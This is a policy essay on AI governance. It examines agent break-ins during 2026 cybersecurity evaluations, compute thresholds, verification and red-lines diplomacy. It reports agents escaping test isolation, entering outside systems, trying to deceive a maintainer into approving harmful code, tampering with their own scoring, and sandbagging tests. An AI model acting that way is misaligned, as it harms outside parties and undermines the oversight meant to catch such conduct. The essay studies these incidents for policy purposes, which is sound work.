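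*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues, much as Birkland does, that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. It also argues that hoping for such a disaster is callous. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *AI risks are here* said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine also matter.

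The hypothesis is useless if supporters can count every new rule as a success and dismiss every failure as an event that was too small. It would be weakened if an incident met all four conditions and no binding rule followed within Birkland's two years, if the rules that followed were already in progress, or if governments responded mainly by spending more on AI. For the 2026 incidents, the two years end in the summer of 2028.

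### The disclosures of July and August 2026

All three disclosures concerned tests of how well AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) can attack computer systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular.

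The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026. The report records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person into approving harmful code for a public software project, but the person refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

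| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached outsiders | They broke out of isolation | Testers left a connection open by mistake | Testers allowed internet access on purpose |
| Who was affected | Mainly Hugging Face | Three organisations | People who maintain public software, and others |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, within four days |
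| Known damage | Some private data and credentials taken | Some private data and credentials taken | None found |

AISI made the test conditions permissive to measure the most the models could do. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Even so, some agents overstepped when they could have solved the task as intended. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so neither that number nor the 8% of runs affected shows how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

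Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI disclosed another break-in on the same day as AISI's disclosure, and Meta later admitted a similar one.

### Victim, culprit, intent and damage

The incidents had real victims, but most were organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The person whom the agent tried to deceive is a more sympathetic figure, but they were not harmed and AISI did not name them. So nobody could do in Congress what Elliston Berry did there in the campaign against sexual deepfakes.

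Nobody seriously disputed that AI agents had done these things, because the companies had records and said so themselves. Experts disagreed about whom to blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, replied in effect that developers have enormous incentives to prevent such behaviour and still can't. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring.

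Anthropic's account of its incidents also changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, that is, of getting the model to behave as its developers intend. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described them as both. In AISI's case, part of the blame fell on a government body whose job is to find such dangers.

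No person appears to have intended any of the break-ins. The agents' own records are harder to interpret. One OpenAI agent described its actions as "arguably unauthorized", while others refused to take part. One Anthropic model continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, and a newer model stopped. AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

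The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises that an AI agent's understanding may affect how investigators judge the people who supervised it, but does not by itself meet any legal standard of intent. Records showing that an agent noted a rule and then broke it may still affect public opinion, because such an agent looks more like a wrongdoer than a faulty valve does. But if people blame the agent, they may be slower to blame the company.

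Damage was the weakest element. In this respect the incidents resemble Three Mile Island much more than the *Exxon Valdez*, and they allow a similar defence. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism". But both also listed their own mistakes, and AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

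### What the incidents changed

The clearest effects were inside the companies. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the review uncovered other incidents. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests while it improved its safeguards, and it paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. AISI promised monitoring that could stop an agent during a test and tighter limits on internet access.

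Not everything the companies described was a response to the incidents. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, but that effort began in April.

Politicians and officials also reacted directly, though none of the reactions described here created a new legal duty. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face break-in within two days of OpenAI's announcement. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports renewed calls for regulation. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version legislators first passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the incident. "The law shouldn't give them a choice,"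 he wrote (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

In September the US Senate became much more active on AI. Senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

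The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). But Washington did get the voluntary White House accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

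The timing fits a short window of opportunity but is weak evidence that the incidents opened it, because Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a law on testing advanced AI in September 2025. The break-ins may still have influenced Congress indirectly. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article gives past incidents as one reason the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026.

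### Why wide concern has not produced enforcement

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in October that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Both polls came after the incidents, but a single poll can't show whether the incidents raised the numbers.

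Neither figure measures how many people would change their vote over AI. Telling a pollster that you are concerned takes no effort, and even someone who fears for human survival can still vote on the price of food. A legislator who knows this has little to lose by doing nothing.

Concern also doesn't identify a breach. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast hasn't said which act a company should be punished for, or who should punish it. Published polls may make it something like common knowledge that most people are worried, but they don't establish a point at which everyone expects everyone else to act. In September, senators were considering a duty of care, a power to block models and, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. A voter worried about AI could reasonably support any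 of these proposals or none.

The political mood in Washington was also unfavourable to legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. With elections due in November, Congress had almost run out of time to act by mid-September, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). The president would sign a voluntary accord and the companies would accept it, much as Congress could pass funding for school security.

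Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to need international coordination. They propose a framework that governments could share while choosing their own responses.

### Wei Dai's argument about visible problems

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in 2025 that making a danger visible is not always enough, and that fixing only the visible part could make matters worse. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until someone solves it. They may overlook an illegible problem and allow the release.

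Suppose a company needs one year to stop its models escaping from tests, and five years to find out whether they have harmful aims that no test reveals. If its board understands only the first problem, the company will release the models after one year with the second unsolved. Faster work on escapes would bring the release forward. Dai concludes that solving highly legible problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or may even make one more likely. Making an illegible problem legible could be almost as valuable as solving it, because the board would then wait for a solution.

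One reply is that companies don't wait to solve obvious problems before release. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI, about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore even obvious problems, solving them doesn't speed up release, and making other problems obvious won't slow it down. Another reply, which Dai associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers learn what they need for the harder problems by working on today's visible ones. Some critics also distrust the form of the argument, since people could use it against almost any improvement by predicting that others will respond badly.

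Others share Dai's worry but think the harm comes about differently. They think the usual fixes for visible bad behaviour can make hidden problems worse. Their main example is training a model on human ratings, which may teach it to please its raters rather than to be safe.

The events of 2026 give Dai's premise some support, because two leading companies stopped part of their work when a problem became obvious. They also began restarting it once they had better isolation and monitoring, whether or not they fully understood why the models had misbehaved. But the pauses affected training and testing, not the sale of existing models, and mostly lasted weeks.

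In Anthropic's follow-up work, by contrast, a visible failure also drew attention to a much less visible cause, cheating in training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. However, Anthropic had been worried about this problem for months before the incidents.

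### When incidents become routine

Repeated incidents may also stop alarming people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The managers who approved the January 1986 launch sincerely believed it was safe, but a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

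Signs of the same habit appeared before the disclosures. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. One OpenAI team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Barkett and colleagues call this kind of failure, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, structural secrecy. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admitted it was too slow to reconsider.

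A run of harmless incidents is poor evidence of safety. If each incident had a 5% chance of causing serious damage, ten in a row would still have a 60% chance of causing none. For fifty in a row, that chance would fall to about 8%.

Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, so their work shows how organisations drift towards disaster but not how often. The pauses of August 2026 were also the opposite of drift. Incidents close together can reinforce each other, at least at first. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within a year.

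Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after each incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough for failures in testing. That may well be true of any single case, but if every break-in ends with an apology and a repair, developers and the public may come to see break-ins as a normal part of building AI, much as shipyard workers once saw breathlessness as part of the job.

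## Which features of catastrophic AI risk advocates can change

Advocates of rules on catastrophic AI risk can choose which older rules to extend and which acts to forbid, and those choices affect whether anyone could enforce the resulting rules. They can't point to victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. And if break-ins by AI agents come to seem routine, advocates can't rely on the next incident to persuade governments.

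| Feature | Can advocates change it? | By what means | How the attempt can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Hardly | Publicise people whom smaller, related failures have hurt | Legislators fix the smaller failure and leave the larger danger |
| Attribution | Partly | Make companies keep logs and report incidents; settle in advance who is liable | Companies look for fewer problems so that they have less to report |
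| Analogue | Yes | Extend a rule or promise that governments or companies already accept | The new rule inherits the old one's gaps, or companies stop making promises |
| Definition of breach | Yes | Forbid a step that outsiders can observe | Developers obey the wording while the danger remains |
| Detection | Partly | Track chips, log large training runs, give inspectors access | Inspectors learn secrets, or developers move to sites nobody watches |
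| Cost of complying | Partly | Narrow the rule; make access to markets depend on compliance | A narrow rule misses the danger, or companies leave strict markets |

Advocates have the most control over the analogue and the definition of a breach, because they write the proposals. Detection takes engineering and access to data centres, but money and research can improve it. Victims, attribution and cost depend more on events and other people's decisions.

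Good records can show who did what. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Records help less when several AI agents contribute to one harm. *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of agents that together create a biosecurity risk. If one company's agent finds a method and another company's agent orders the materials, neither company's logs may look alarming.

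Advocates can't make caution free for AI companies, but they can try to make companies that refuse it lose sales. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call on AI security before they can enter a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted to make the power to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The ozone treaty's trade restrictions used the same kind of pressure, but a company would lose little by leaving a market as small as Barbados. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a workshop of 76 experts, warns that AI companies might avoid regions with strict rules.

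### Extending promises that companies and governments have made

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers are accountable for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Developers can dispute each comparison, since a language model is not much like an aeroplane, but they have more trouble disputing limits they set for themselves.

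At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for halting further development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Participants in The Future Society's workshop suggested that regulators should mainly measure whether companies keep to such limits.

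Relying on companies' own limits spares advocates an argument about whether a limit is reasonable. But those limits differ, and a regulator that enforced each company's own would penalize the companies that had promised most. Companies can also drop their promises, as Anthropic did with a promise to pause. Governments could avoid both problems by turning the promises into a common minimum that also applies to companies that promised nothing.

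In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing required little of either government, because neither wanted to hand over that decision. Advocates could present a ban on AI that copies itself without permission as another application of the principle of human control, though a developer would give up more by accepting it.

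Advocates can also borrow the rule for medicines, under which the company must prove that a drug is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. This requirement would make a breach easier to establish, provided regulators agree on what counts as a demonstration.

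### One prohibition in three drafts

Suppose two governments want to forbid dangerous frontier AI and are choosing between three wordings.

| Draft | Would two regulators agree that a breach occurred? | Does the breach show before harm? | How could a developer obey the wording while the danger remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may build a system that could cause a catastrophe | Rarely, until a catastrophe happens | Not reliably | Commission a study that finds the risk negligible |
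| No one may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without a licence | Usually, if they see the same records | Yes | Get the same abilities from less computation |
| No one may release a model that has not passed an external test | Yes, if they accept the same test | Before release, but not before internal use | Train the model to pass, or use it without releasing it |

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer with experience at technology companies, objects to wordings like the first draft because they define what is forbidden by its result. If a breach means causing human extinction, nobody can prove a breach before it happens, and nobody would be left to enforce the law afterwards. The word "could" might allow earlier enforcement, but regulators would still have to agree on how likely a catastrophe has to be, and then on how likely it is.

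Hernandez would instead forbid the steps that make a catastrophe possible. Nuclear agreements limit particular materials and tests. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. An AI law could similarly name abilities such as replicating without permission, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people. She offers these only as illustrations. If advocates leave the definition to legislators, she expects legislators to pick whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power, and companies to design around it. She also warns that companies will treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business.

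A precise rule can still be easy to evade. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling rifles that fired the same way.

A vague ban is also more workable within a single country. Since 2013, British law has let the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of abusive schemes that obey the letter of the law. The authority doesn't have to guess whether another country will agree that a scheme is abusive. A government could add a vague ban to a more precise law as a backstop, but two governments would struggle to enforce it together.

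### What a computing limit measures

The second draft gives regulators a quantity they can count, the number of operations performed. If a developer runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 58 days.

If the run lasts 60 days, a regulator who assumes 40% utilization counts 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and finds a breach, while one who assumes 30% counts 0.78 × 10<sup>26</sup> and finds none. They would agree if both had the developer's logs, which would be the kind of public signal that lets countries enforce a threshold together.

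The larger problem is that the number tracks ability less well every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An American executive order used the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> in October 2023. If the trend continued, a developer could match the same performance in October 2026, 36 months later, with:

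**10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>36/8</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations**

That is about a twenty-third of the original amount, below both the EU's lower threshold and California's. The estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues gave a range of five to fourteen months for each halving, so the three-year saving could be anywhere from sixfold to nearly 150-fold. They also measured how well models predict text, not how dangerous the models are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests.

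Individual models show the same drift. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by a standard estimate. That is roughly a sixth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

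Developers can also stay under a limit by training a small model on a large model's answers, or by letting a model do more computation each time someone uses it. Experts at the workshop in London therefore wanted computing rules that change as methods improve, according to The Future Society.

Computing power still separates a student's project from a frontier laboratory's largest model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. California and the EU already use their thresholds roughly this way. The second draft relies more heavily on its threshold, because a dangerous model just below it would not need a licence.

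### Whether two testers would agree

The third draft deals more directly with what a model can do. Two regulators could easily agree on whether a company had a certificate but might disagree about whether the model deserved one.

Suppose a safety test gives a model 100 attempts at a hacking task, and the model fails the test if it succeeds at least 20 times. If its true success rate is 20%, two testers will reach opposite verdicts about half the time by chance. If its true rate is 10%, they will almost always agree that it passed. One official result would settle the borderline cases, as it would for a disputed death toll.

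They would also have to agree on what to test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model risks from advanced AI. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it into component failures and giving each a probability. This works only if they can list the main ways a reactor might fail, and a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed.

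Jackson and colleagues compare two newer methods. One traces particular scenarios from a model's abilities to the damage and estimates how likely and severe each one is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, which analysts can update with new test results. Both depend on expert judgement where data are missing, so two careful regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

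Uplift studies offer a more concrete test. They compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same task to show how much the model adds. Such a study would suit a rule about help with weapons better than one about loss of control. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, or deliberately do badly on it, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

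The third draft also doesn't cover models that a developer keeps in-house. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing, before any release of the kind the draft forbids. To close this gap, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for developers to be required to show that their most capable systems are safe for internal use too. It also calls for auditors who set the scope of their own tests and can publish the results, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

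The second and third drafts would work better as one rule. It could require a licence for developers who exceed a computing limit, which would be lowered from time to time, and the licence could require an external test before the developer uses the model for anything important. Developers would then gain less by not releasing a model, though they could still avoid both requirements by staying below the limit.

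Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, suggested a simpler sign of danger in September 2026. According to Stanciuc, he said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Whether an AI has escaped is close to a yes-or-no fact, so two regulators who saw the logs could probably agree on it. But a rule that punished every escape would reward companies for running fewer tests or not looking closely at the results. It would be safer to require a pause and an investigation after an escape, and to penalize companies only for hiding one.

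### What inspectors can verify about training and chips

Outsiders can already find the largest AI data centres in satellite images, and permits and power connections help analysts estimate how many chips a site could run. The supply of advanced chips is also fairly easy to follow at its source, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them.

Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in. But installing it was optional, and smugglers presumably wouldn't do so.

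None of this shows what a chip has been computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was helping to train, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then pick some chips at random and rerun short pieces of the training. If the results matched the snapshots, the record was probably accurate.

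Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a secret training run used 5% of the chips at a site and inspectors checked 100 at random, they would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. If the run used only 0.1%, they would miss it about 90% of the time. The method therefore suits rules on very large runs. It also assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

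*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely separate ways, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these still need substantial research, and no agreement between rival governments yet relies on such a system.

Some measures need less new technology. Cloud companies could log large AI jobs, as experts suggested in London, though this would miss developers that own their chips. Developers could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a document such as a safety plan. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code. Inspectors could then prove that a company had rewritten its plan, but they couldn't use the code to judge the plan's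 quality.

Inspectors can't reliably find a small training run in an ordinary data centre, a stolen copy of a model or a better algorithm in a researcher's head. They also can't prove that a model has no hidden aims. The Future Society lists this as one of the main obstacles to enforcing limits on loss of control, along with governments' likely demands for national security exemptions. A government could use chip monitors to spy on its rivals or its citizens, and fear of exposing secrets has blocked arms inspections before.

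### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to get governments to define a breach is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage. It began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and urged governments to agree internationally on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it at first, and over 300 have now signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

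The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up in each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

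The organisers see possible convergence in this. But the same organisations convened the meetings, and people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour having some. The London participants also named critical infrastructure and human rights, and The Future Society notes that not everyone agreed on the red lines they discussed. Sharing a list of topics also falls far short of sharing a definition. Many countries already punish people for making sexual images of children, so a red line there can build on existing law. On loss of control, participants pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit on how much it may do would look arbitrary.

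The campaign hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, define them more clearly in Geneva in July, and open negotiations by the end of the year. In India, 88 countries and organisations adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive, human-centred AI. Participants at a meeting in Geneva were still pressing for agreed red lines, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

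The most encouraging step came on 21 September 2026, when leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the president of Finland. They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Three days later, more than 27 heads of state and government supported the call, by AI Safety Connect's count. The initial list of signatories included no leaders from the United States or China, and such a rule would largely fail without those two states.

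CeSIA, The Future Society and their partner AI Safety Connect welcomed the leaders' call and made a more specific request, that governments limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. Companies already set their own limits on this, and governments would turn those into a common threshold that an independent body could verify.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA complained that the call was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk. He wanted them to finish it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

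As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on red lines, and with less than a month left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Guterres has been asking them to start talks on something milder, on a timetable that runs to late 2027. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But governments lack a text that defines a breach and its consequences.

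### If the first rule draws the wrong line

Governments that wait may find the technology too entrenched to change, but if they act early, companies can adapt to the first rule and then defend it. If a law required a licence for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, companies would become skilled at training just below that threshold and would then have a reason to oppose lowering it.

Supporters of early rules reply that the rules can start too broad and be narrowed as people learn more. That would be cautious, but it would also stop harmless work, and the affected companies would lobby hardest in the first few years.

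The Montreal Protocol dealt with this partly by making its limits easy to change. If members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten limits on already controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. An AI agreement could keep the licensing requirement fixed and let a technical body revise the threshold each year. This would work less well if efficiency improved faster than governments could vote, or if members disagreed about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

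### When repeated alarms lose credibility

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that international bodies have issued too many urgent declarations on AI without action to back them up. Each new declaration is therefore less persuasive, much as printing money makes each note worth less. Declarations can also harm the people they are meant to protect, because the appearance of regulation reduces the pressure for actual regulation.

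Floridi doesn't object to all non-binding agreements. European data protection law grew out of decades of them. He suggests four signs that a text may lead to binding rules:

- It has an expiry date or a review.
- It prepares for a binding agreement by a stated time.
- It gives particular duties to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

The leaders' call of September 2026 does poorly on this test. It sets no date, and it asks for testing and incident reports without requiring the signatories to do anything themselves. The White House accord does better on two counts because it gives six named companies a deadline for hiring auditors, but nobody has said it prepares for a law. Floridi treats the signs as necessary but not sufficient.

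His argument is mostly conceptual, and he doesn't measure whether people pay less attention to the tenth declaration than to the first. The jump from three leaders to 135 suggests that interest hasn't run out, although leaders can raise a concern in a speech without giving anything up. He also says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. The ozone treaty grew out of a weak framework convention, so the pattern he doubts has occurred at least once.

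Campaigners face a related risk when they attach a warning to a date. The Global Call said that 2026 "must be the year the world acts". If the year ends with neither an agreement nor a catastrophe, opponents can present the warning as a false alarm, even though a missed political deadline isn't evidence of how dangerous the models are. A warning tied to an event would stay credible longer. Advocates could ask governments to commit now to what they will do if, for example, a model copies itself to outside computers without permission. If that never happens, governments will have lost little by committing, and nobody will have made a prediction that failed.

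### Tying the cause to present harms

The Global Call puts children's safety beside loss of control. This gives the campaign living victims to point to and allies who care little about superintelligence. It could also cause attention to either harm to crowd out attention to the other.

Critics of the movement often say that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers.

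The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. So the distraction that critics fear didn't appear, at least among ordinary readers.

The experiments are good evidence about public concern but weak evidence about what legislators and funders do. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill, or a charity with money for one campaign, has to choose. The experiments also measured worry shortly after people read some headlines, and years of coverage might have effects that a few headlines don't.

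People who want rules on catastrophic risk may have more reason to worry about the opposite displacement, in which laws on present harms crowd out the rules they want. Since voters care more about present harms, a government could pass a popular law on chatbots and children and tell voters it had dealt with AI. Advocates can partly guard against this by proposing duties that serve both causes. For example, a law could require companies to report whenever a model evades its safeguards. That duty would cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hide their conversations and an agent that breaks out of a test, while a ban on sexual deepfakes would not cover the agent.
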